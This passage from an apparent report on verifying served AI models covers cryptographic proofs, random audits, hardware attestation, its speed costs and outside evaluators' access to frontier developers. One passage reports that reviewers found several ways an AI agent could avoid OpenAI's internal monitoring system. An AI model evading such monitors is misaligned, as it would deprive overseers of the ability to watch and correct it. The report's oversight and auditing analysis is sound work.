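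The full system has run on two small models. The first test used a consumer GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the others used a newer one with 84 gigabytes, so the times are not directly comparable.

| Model | Samples | GPU proving time | Verification on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | 3,752 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | 450 seconds | 10.8 seconds |
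| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 160 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

The paper also reports a verification time of about 10 milliseconds, but only for a small test calculation. The faster program used for that test cannot yet verify the proof of a complete answer.

The 450-second proof has a weaker guarantee than the first one. It takes 51 samples from each pool, and the target is an error of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, after up to 2³⁰ attempts. The client or an auditor also has to supply a random number after the provider has committed to the answer. The first proof, which takes longer, needs no such exchange, and it covered 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token visible answer.

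The test on Qwen3-4B used two samples per pool, which would fail one time in four to detect a pool in which half the items were bad. The test shows that the software can handle a model of this size, but such a proof would give a customer very little assurance. On a model with 30 billion parameters, Song has tested only a component. That test proved 64 pieces of matrix arithmetic with public weights but did not connect them to the answer.

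In 14 test cases on Qwen3-0.6B, each using 12 samples, the system also accepted the one honest proof and rejected the 13 dishonest ones, including cases with 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt.

The 153-sample proof took 570 seconds, including preparation and GPU proving, for an answer that the model had written in 5.5 seconds. A provider that proved every answer this way would need about a hundred times as much computing for the proofs as for the answers. Song suggests committing to every answer but proving only a random 1% of them, so that the proofs would take about as much computing as the answers. Memory is another limit, since this proof needed 100 gigabytes on the host computer for one of the smallest models in use.

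Song used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to verify many parts of the security argument, including every entry in the sampling table. The formal work does not yet show that the proof-building software correctly implements the abstract system the theorems describe. A programming mistake could therefore undermine a proof even though the theorems are correct.

### IMMACULATE's random audits

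In *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, February 2026), the provider has to prove, for a small random selection of requests, that the model behaved very much like the one the provider had committed to. The auditor does not need to know that each operation was correct.

The provider commits to a full-precision version of its model but serves customers with the usual, less precise one. For every answer, it saves data about the model's choices, about a kilobyte per token, and sends the customer a commitment to that data. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's and reveals itself only after receiving the answers, when the provider can no longer change the saved data.

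For each audited answer, the provider feeds the same tokens through the full-precision model and proves how far its probabilities are from those of the deployed model. One measure of this is the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum of |deployed probability − full-precision probability| over all tokens

Suppose the deployed model gave "red" a probability of 0.60 and "blue" 0.40, and the full-precision model gives them 0.52 and 0.48. The distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.08. Rounding causes many small distances but very few large ones. In tests on Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens at normal 16-bit precision, 1.7% at 8-bit precision, and 11% when the much smaller Llama 3 8B answered instead.

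The audit flags an answer if too many of its tokens have a large distance. Across the models and question sets, it flagged between 42% and 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from an 8-bit version. The auditor can make up for the low rate for quantization by checking thousands of answers. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests and the audit detects only 1% of those, each audited answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the provider, and auditing 3,000 answers would expose it at least once about 95% of the time.

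To protect honest providers, Guo and colleagues propose rejecting a provider only if at least four of the 3,000 answers in a day fail. The dishonest provider in this example would have at least a 30% chance of rejection each day. If the days are independent, its chance of avoiding rejection for 30 days would be less than 1 in 44,000.

If the audit wrongly flags no more than one honest answer in 100,000, the chance that it rejects an honest provider is less than one in ten million per day. That assumption is the least certain part of the argument. The researchers tested only a few thousand answers and saw no wrongful flags, and they estimated the rate by extrapolating from the most extreme distances they had seen. If the real rate were one in 1,000, an honest provider would fail as often as the dishonest one in the example.

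The system slowed normal serving by 1% or less on models with up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than any FlashProve-Next has handled. But the prototype ran the proving step inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor instead of producing zero-knowledge proofs, so the auditor had to trust the hardware. Even then, an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal inference. Checking 3,000 requests would take as long as serving 1.2 to 2.7 million, which a company with billions of requests a day might accept. Zero-knowledge proofs would take considerably longer.

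IMMACULATE is also less useful to a customer who disputes one particular bill, because it relies on many audits and a single answer from a quantized model would usually pass. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that it covers inflated token counts, as a special case of model substitution, but they did not test this separately.

### Committed, advertised and tested models

All of these systems tie an answer to a commitment, which *Seal, Then Sample* describes as binding "particular weights, not a marketing name". A customer who pays for a named model therefore also needs to know that the commitment belongs to that model. If a provider published a commitment to the wrong model, by mistake or on purpose, every later proof could be valid even though every customer got the wrong model.

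For an open-weight model, anyone can check the provider's commitment by computing one from the developer's published files and comparing the two. If the proof uses a whole-number version of the model, the provider also has to publish how it converted the model, so that others can repeat the conversion and measure how closely the result matches the original.

The one-time proof in FlashProve-Next establishes that the commitment contains properly encoded weights, but not that they are the weights the developer described in its announcement. Outsiders cannot confirm this for a closed model. Someone with access to the model would have to do so, and customers would have to trust them.

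The same applies to safety tests. Suppose an outside laboratory tests a model in May without recording the model's commitment, and the developer starts issuing proofs in June. The proofs can show that customers in June and July got the same committed model, but not that the laboratory tested that model. If the laboratory had confirmed the commitment during its tests, a later proof could connect a customer's answer to the tested weights, subject to the proof's threshold.

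Even if a commitment shows that the weights are unchanged, the test results may no longer apply, because a new system prompt can change how the same weights behave. FlashProve-Next includes the hidden prompt in `model_id`, so the identifier changes whenever the provider edits the prompt. Outsiders would learn that the provider had changed something, but not whether it had corrected a spelling mistake or removed a safety instruction.

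A valid proof does not measure how much computing the provider did. *Seal, Then Sample* cites research from 2026 showing that secret weights can satisfy a large model's equations with much less work than its advertised size implies. A customer who pays more for a larger model therefore needs evidence about the weights as well as a proof that the provider used them.

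## Hardware attestation of the model and its software

Running a model in a trusted execution environment usually slows it by a few percent, far less than proving its answers cryptographically would. But the customer has to trust the companies that made the chips. Cai and colleagues describe this as a shift from trusting the provider's honesty to trusting the manufacturer's integrity.

The operator of an ordinary server can read or change anything in its memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts a program's memory with keys that the operator never receives, and it detects tampering from outside. Current server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, through features called TDX (Intel) and SEV-SNP (AMD). Language models run mostly on GPUs, so NVIDIA has extended the protection to its recent data-centre GPUs,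 which exchange encrypted data with the processor.

### An attested request from start to finish

Cai and colleagues built an endpoint for Llama 3 8B that customers can check in this way. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads: the firmware, the core of the operating system, a small startup program and a line of settings. The resulting 96-character code is called the measurement, and any change to the software or settings would produce a different one.

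The rest of the software is on a disk, which the processor does not measure directly. The line of settings contains the disk's expected hash, and the startup program checks the disk against this hash before continuing. Because the measurement covers both the startup program and the settings, it indirectly covers the disk.

The serving program then hashes the model's weights and checks that a given model name always has the same hash. This program has to be open source so that outsiders can confirm that it performs the check, but the weights can stay private. As with a cryptographic commitment, outsiders can compare the hash with the developer's files only if the weights are open. For a closed-weight model, the customer learns only that the name still refers to the same weights.

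The program also generates a pair of keys inside the protected memory. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the program has the private key needed to read it. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, notes that the private key exists only in that memory and disappears when the machine restarts. The processor puts the measurement and a fingerprint of the public key into a report and signs it. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.

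Before sending a prompt, the customer's software makes three comparisons:

1. The signature on the report must trace back to the manufacturer.
2. The measurement must match the one that the customer, or a reviewer the customer trusts, calculated from the published code.
3. The public key in the report must be the one that secures the connection.

The third comparison links the report to the machine that will answer. If all three succeed, the customer sends the prompt through a channel that ends inside the protected program, so the provider's other equipment passes along data it cannot read.

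The processor's measurement does not cover the GPU, so the GPU needs its own report. On NVIDIA's system, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted link only after this chain of checks succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

### Privacy, the model's identity and the token count

Companies sell this technology mainly as a way to keep prompts secret from whoever runs the server. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private model serving, starts from the risks that the provider and the cloud company whose machines it rents can each read customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists the customer's ability to verify the program as an "optional" requirement. Without it, the system could still keep the data private, but the customer would have to trust the model owner's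 claim that it does.

In its survey of trusted computing, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidentiality, which hides data, from computational integrity, which ensures that a computer ran the program it was supposed to run. A customer who wants to know which model answered needs computational integrity, but a service can provide either property without the other. If its measurement leaves out the weights, a service could keep every prompt secret while answering with a cheaper model. A service that attests to its weights could still read the prompts, for example to look for misuse, if the published program openly sends it a copy.

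Attestation could also help customers check token counts. The serving program handles every token, including the hidden reasoning. If the published code counts the tokens and returns the total through the encrypted channel, the operator cannot alter the figure, and the customer can compare it with the invoice. This would expose charges for tokens the model never generated, but not needlessly long reasoning. Apple, Google and Cohere do not mention token counts in their accounts of attestation.

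### What deployed services attest to

Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. It promised that devices would send data only to servers that attest to "running publicly listed software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) reports that the company extended the service to Google's data centres, with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors. Apple says it will publish all the programs involved and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. It does not say whether the attestation covers the weights.

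The first outside study of the service, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026), had to test the model by its behaviour. The researchers ran exam questions through it between December 2025 and early March 2026. They repeated some requests to check whether Apple had changed the model during that time and got the same answers, although news of a new model had come out in January. The model scored noticeably lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, than Apple had reported for the same style of prompt. The researchers think differences in configuration are the most important cause, but they also list the possibility that Apple serves a slightly different model from the one it tested. Comparing an attested hash of the weights with the hash of the model Apple had tested would have shown whether the two models were the same.

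Google's servers attest mostly to one another. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's system-level attestation as "internal-facing". Google checks each server against Google's own reference values and gives a secret key to those that pass. Users' devices connect only to servers that hold this key. Google also publishes hashes of its application programs in a public ledger before the programs handle traffic, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. The paper does not mention attesting to the weights of Google's Gemini models.

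Cohere, a smaller developer, gives customers more to check. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that measurements for its Model Vault Encrypted service cover the firmware, the core of the operating system and the "inference workload". The customer's software does not connect if the measurements don't match the expected values. Cohere does not specify whether the workload includes the model's weights.

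Red Hat, a software company, and Tinfoil, a confidential-computing host, describe a way to protect a proprietary model's weights in Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*. The weights are encrypted and signed, then unlocked only after the hardware passes attestation. The main purpose is to prevent theft, but a signature on the weights could also help a customer identify the model.

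| System | Software that outsiders can check | Attestation of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues' endpoint | Everything from the firmware to the open serving program | Yes, through a hash |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Published programs | Not stated |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of application programs; attestation evidence planned | Not stated |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Firmware, operating system and serving software | Not stated |
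| Red Hat and Tinfoil's design | Software that must pass attestation before it gets the weights | Signed weights |

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, a security company, sets out principles for designing such a system and does not describe a service that customers can use.

### How much speed the protection costs

In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 7B on a rented H100 GPU with and without protection. Protection reduced throughput (tokens per second) by 4.4 to 7.5%, and the loss shrank as the batches and inputs grew. Cai and colleagues found a wider range with Llama 3 8B on one H100. Throughput fell by 15.4% when the server handled one request at a time but by only 2.9% when it handled 64 together, which is closer to how a busy provider works. With 64 requests, protection increased the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

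Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing vendor Confidential.ai, published measurements for NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs in June 2026. They found that calculations on the GPU itself ran at almost normal speed, and that nearly all the loss came from communication. Each instruction from the processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B with vLLM, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step of generating text:

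185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

With eight requests in a batch, a step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, so throughput fell by a third. Larger batches take longer per step, but protection adds about the same delay, so throughput falls by a smaller fraction.

| Model and GPUs | Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, one H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
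| Llama 3 8B, one H100 | 1 request at a time | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, one H100 | 64 requests together | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, one B200, unmodified software | 16 to 64 requests together | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, patched software | 1 to 32 requests together | 0.6% or less |
| MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s, patched software | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, patched software | 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
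| MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s, patched software | 32 requests, 256-token answers | 14.4% |

The throughput loss depends heavily on the software. In the Qwen3-8B test, the protection forced the server to wait for each step's tokens before it could schedule the next step. In the worst of those results, a provider would need 64% more GPUs to produce the same amount of text. NVIDIA's patches let the server schedule the next step while it waits, as it could without the protection, and this removed almost all of the loss in the single-GPU test with Qwen2.5-72B. In tests with other lengths of input and output, that model's median loss was 1.2% and the highest was 6.5%.

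When a model runs on several GPUs, the chips also have to encrypt the data they send one another. The encryption slowed their links by about 10 to 18%. The effect on throughput depends on how engineers divide the model among the GPUs. In one comparison with short answers, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 9% of its throughput with 4,000-token inputs and 14.5% with 32,000-token inputs. Qwen3.5-397B was divided in a way that needed less traffic between GPUs, and its loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same increase in input length.

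Reading a prompt causes a burst of traffic between GPUs. A long answer spreads this overhead over more tokens, so reasoning models benefit because they tend to write long answers.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure whether protection slows data transfer between servers, which could matter a lot for frontier models too big for one server. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research in which protected H100 machines exchanged 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 for unprotected ones. The B200 study also excludes the time that attestation takes and assumes that the protection works.

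### Who has to be trusted

The customer depends first on the hardware manufacturers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attestation is worthless if the signing key leaks or the hardware measures the software incorrectly. Most of these systems depend on at least two manufacturers, one for the processor and one for the GPU. Apple tries to make use of this in Google's data centres by requiring evidence from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. Cohere relies on an Intel attestation service to examine the evidence, so when a customer's model runs on Intel processors, Intel both makes the chip and checks the evidence from it.

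Firmware, the permanent software inside the chips, is another weak point because it runs beneath all other software. Apple holds that outsiders should be able to inspect all the software, from the firmware up, and does not rely on the chips' isolation alone.

Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some of these protections. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that the company's design does not protect against, including physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signs such as timing. Cohere acknowledges the same two risks. Google relies on the physical security of its data centres, and Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware it uses.

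Locked doors and guards protect well against thieves or a dishonest technician, but much less well against the provider, which may control the building. Physical security therefore matters more for detecting model substitution than the privacy literature suggests. Having different companies control the software and the machines, as Apple and Google now do, helps because cheating would probably require both to take part.

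Someone also has to read the code, because the measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe or does what the provider says. NVIDIA warns that its protection does not help if the serving program has a security flaw or records the prompts itself. Google had the security firm NCC Group (2025) review its system. The reviewers found two flaws that could let someone disrupt the service and a timing leak that could in theory identify users. Google said that it was fixing the two flaws and that the traffic of many simultaneous users made the leak hard to exploit.

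People who read published code also need to know that the provider is running it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the source gets exactly the same program as the provider and can confirm this by comparing hashes. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple does not offer reproducible builds, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the compiled programs to learn what they do. They also found that Apple's running system did not fully match its published source code, because its servers accepted some access credentials that the code would have rejected. The flaw did not let anyone use the service without authorisation.

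ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wrote in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still recommended it as an additional layer of defence. Treating it as an additional layer is reasonable for privacy, where other safeguards exist, but a customer who uses attestation to identify a closed model may have no other evidence.

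### Chips without comparable support

NVIDIA's A100 and older GPUs do not support confidential computing. The H100 does, but it leaves its memory unencrypted and does not protect the direct links between GPUs, so data moving between them has to take a slower route through the CPU. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both those links and the GPU's memory.

Google runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs. It protects the ordinary processors in its service with AMD's technology, but describes the TPU platform only as "hardened", with properties comparable to a trusted execution environment. Google says administrators cannot log in to these machines or run their own commands on them. Outsiders have to rely on Google's account, whereas an NVIDIA GPU can produce a signed report.

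A protected processor can also supervise an unprotected GPU. In earlier designs, the GPU multiplied the matrices, and the processor tested the products with a quick random check, similar to one used in cryptographic proofs, and did the remaining steps itself. This is slow for language models because large amounts of data must move between the two. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that leaves more of the work on the GPU and uses the processor mainly to check it. On models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and prompts of 6,000 tokens, the first token arrived 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as with the earlier approach. The cryptographic system zkLLM took about a hundred times as long.

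Their method works with any GPU and is designed to show that the computation was correct, which is what a customer who suspects a substitution needs. It is not designed to keep the prompt or the weights secret from the GPU's operator. The commercial services prioritize that secrecy over showing that the computation was correct.

### Why a frontier developer might decline

Cai and colleagues consider provider adoption the main barrier. Their endpoint needs open serving software, and a frontier developer may regard its own software as a trade secret because it determines how cheaply the model runs. The developer could show the code to an auditor instead of publishing it, but customers would then have to trust the auditor.

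Frequent updates add to the work of attestation, because any change to the measured software produces a new measurement, and someone has to review the change before customers can rely on it. Developers also reroute requests and edit hidden instructions, sometimes for safety reasons. The guarantee would cover each of these practices only if it were part of the attested software.

Protection also makes faults harder to find. NVIDIA's detailed performance-tracing tools switch off in protected mode because their output could reveal what is in memory. Such restrictions would probably have made it harder for OpenAI's engineers to find the causes of the 2025 Codex complaints.

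A developer that runs models on several kinds of chip might be able to attest only to answers from the chips that support attestation. It would then have to offer attestation as a separate service or replace hardware that still works. Few customers can pressure it to do either, because the only other sellers of a closed model are resellers and partners that depend on the developer.

Developers have a strong reason of their own to adopt the hardware, which is to prevent theft of their weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND that defines five levels of security for model weights. For the top two levels, which are meant to withstand attacks by states, the report strongly recommends confidential computing and requires that code with access to the weights be audited and signed. A developer that adopted both measures would already have much of what it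 needs to attest to its models.

*private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It named users' privacy and the security of the weights as the benefits. A developer could provide both benefits without showing customers which weights produced their answers.

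## What outside overseers can verify about frontier deployments

A developer that attested to its models could show customers that the same weights and software answered them each day. An overseer, such as a regulator or an independent evaluator, also needs to know whether the model in use is the one that passed the safety tests, whether it has the same safeguards, and what the company runs on its own machines without offering it to anyone.

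Customers cannot answer the last of these questions, because all their checks start with a request to a service. They cannot send requests to a model that only the developer's employees can use.

### Matching questions to evidence

| Overseer's question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the deployed model the one that evaluators tested? | A commitment to the weights, recorded during the tests, and later proofs, attestations or re-runs that refer to it |
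| Are the safeguards the same? | Inspection or attestation of the software around the model; tests of the live service from ordinary accounts |
| What does the company run internally? | Dates of internal releases, usage records, monitoring logs, raw reasoning and interviews |
| How much is AI speeding up the development of new models? | Scores of unreleased models, training metrics and computing records |
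| Has the company declared all its computing? | Lists of chips, control of network connections and re-runs of sampled work |

An unchanged hash of a model's weights does little to verify its safeguards, since many safeguards are separate programs. For example, a developer could tighten or loosen a monitor like the one OpenAI used with GPT-5.3-Codex without changing the main model. Evaluators also have to test the official service, since unofficial resellers can make a model look safer than it is.

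Safeguards inside the company need separate tests. Researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the system that OpenAI used as of July 2026 to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the system, and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. No customer could have discovered either problem. OpenAI says it has since fixed the faults that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this, according to a summary published alongside Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

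### How METR's access grew in 2026

METR has done much of the published outside work on internal deployments. For the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. When developers agree on the terms, they can therefore show outsiders reasoning that they withhold from paying customers.

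METR's other early reviews depended more on what companies had written. After reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This was partly because METR thought a survey of how staff used the company's models was weak evidence about overall risk, given the sample, the questions and the way Anthropic presented them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

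The value of a review depends on its terms as well as its evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Even an unused veto weakens a published review somewhat, because readers do not know whether the company has blocked less favourable ones.

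In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". According to the Japanese-language report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work. It cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it may redact confidential information, and this right mattered a great deal in METR's next report.

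### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models and how much of that speedup comes from AI. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

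Anthropic gave METR metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of compute used for each, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It also shared its own analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work and forecasts for a future model, according to a METR passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the date each model became available to most employees was also useful. These dates let METR place models that the company never released on the same timeline as public ones.

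The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = rate of increase since October 2025 / earlier rate of increase

The result was 1.9, so a year of recent work produced almost as much progress on the index as two earlier years. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

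The same method gave only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later increase look larger.

Most of the METR team concluded, from this and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and a model can get much better at problems with clear answers without improving as much at open-ended work.

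METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current increase, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. If the contributions added up, a doubling would consist of an 80% increase from AI and a 20% increase from everything else, such as new staff.

Employees' estimates were a poor guide to the overall speedup in research. In informal polls, they estimated on average that the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but faster coding does not shorten every part of research. An experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for a long training run, and many experiments produce nothing useful.

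### The difference between the public and private reports

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used numbers from the private report to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

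The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But the statement did not show how close that estimate was to two, the level that triggers consequences under the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

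*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence. Cotra concluded on 6 November, from the public report alone, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

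Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The public version of METR's assessment was therefore informative enough for a well-prepared reader to reach a similar conclusion before the company's announcement, although the reader could not examine most of the reasons for it.

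### What readers of the public version can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its methods and high-level conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

| Subject | What METR could publish | What readers cannot check |
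|---|---|---|
| Benchmark progress | The estimated acceleration and its range under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models, by testing those models themselves |
| AI's share of the acceleration | A rough estimate of 80% | The redacted intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Future progress | General reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low | Details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts |
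| Computing for safety and for capabilities | The fact that Anthropic dropped a planned check | How the company divides its computing |
| Redactions | A list of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss | Whether each redaction was necessary |

A reader can therefore judge how sensitive the benchmark result is to METR's assumptions, but has to take the 80% largely on trust. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it might have led other experts to a different conclusion from METR's.

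Mowshowitz notes that an earlier benchmark estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when METR included the latest unreleased models. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its normal rate. An overseer who tests only released models would therefore learn of a change in pace late.

METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic supplied the scores, just as the provider supplies the fingerprints in an audit of hidden tokens. Several kinds of records and separate interviews would make a false account harder to keep consistent, but METR did not independently confirm that the named models had earned those scores. METR has said that its practices in an earlier review of Anthropic would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the process.

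News coverage left out some of METR's caution. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the story as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without the restriction to well-specified tasks.

### Why companies withhold evidence, and the replies

Anthropic says it keeps some evidence private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as information about training and computing. It said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

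The argument for withholding this evidence concerns safety as well as business. If the evidence contains methods that speed up AI research, publishing it could help every developer move faster, including careless ones. But this argument is stronger for some of what Anthropic withheld than for the rest. A detailed account of how the company removed a bottleneck could be very useful to a rival, while an overall estimate of algorithmic progress would probably help much less. Readers cannot tell which kind of information a particular redaction covers.

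Security is another concern, because an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target. In its August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. If evaluators work on company hardware, as METR's team at Anthropic can, less sensitive material has to leave the company.

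Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues in a personal capacity for publishing as much evidence about risk as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, but they could judge difficult questions for themselves. They could also see which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly ones. Their incentives would differ from the industry's, since they would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress.

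Cotra also argues that developers need to learn from one another's safety work. Legal and social obstacles make private exchanges difficult, so they learn mainly from publications. But Anthropic's objection also rests on the fact that developers learn from what others publish. A rival that reads the evidence can copy a better method of monitoring agents, which most people would welcome, or a faster way to train models. The case for publication is therefore strongest when evaluators can separate safety methods from ways to speed up training, which may be hardest to do with evidence about research acceleration.

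Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

A government could also read the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could see the full METR report. This would address the concern about competitors if Congress kept the material secret, but the public would then rely on legislators' judgement as well as METR's.

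METR also depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It disclosed that a team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but it does not make an evaluator independent of a company that can deny it access in future.

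### Graded audits and the problem of standards

Readers can learn little about an audit's thoroughness from its name, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would probably fall well short of the top level, because METR relied on the company's records and could not have ruled out a determined attempt to mislead it.

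The higher levels would give readers more assurance but require deeper access, which strengthens objections about security and trade secrets. A company might reasonably accept an auditor who reads its safety reports but refuse one who can inspect every training run.

Cotra argues that an auditor needs a precise claim to test, and that companies' public claims about losing control of AI are mostly too general to confirm or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore thinks that, for now, outsiders should mainly investigate and produce new evidence. This objection applies less to claims about deployment. A company's claim that it serves the weights an evaluator tested is precise, and an auditor could check it before experts agree on what risk is acceptable.

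### Running safety tests inside trusted hardware

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train a model to answer them well. Developers, in turn, risk theft if they give evaluators the model's weights. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 paper by Christoph Schnabl and colleagues, proposes to protect both the questions and the weights by running the test in a trusted execution environment. The environment receives the model and the questions, runs an agreed program and releases the result. Attestation shows which program ran, so neither side has to trust the other's account of the test.

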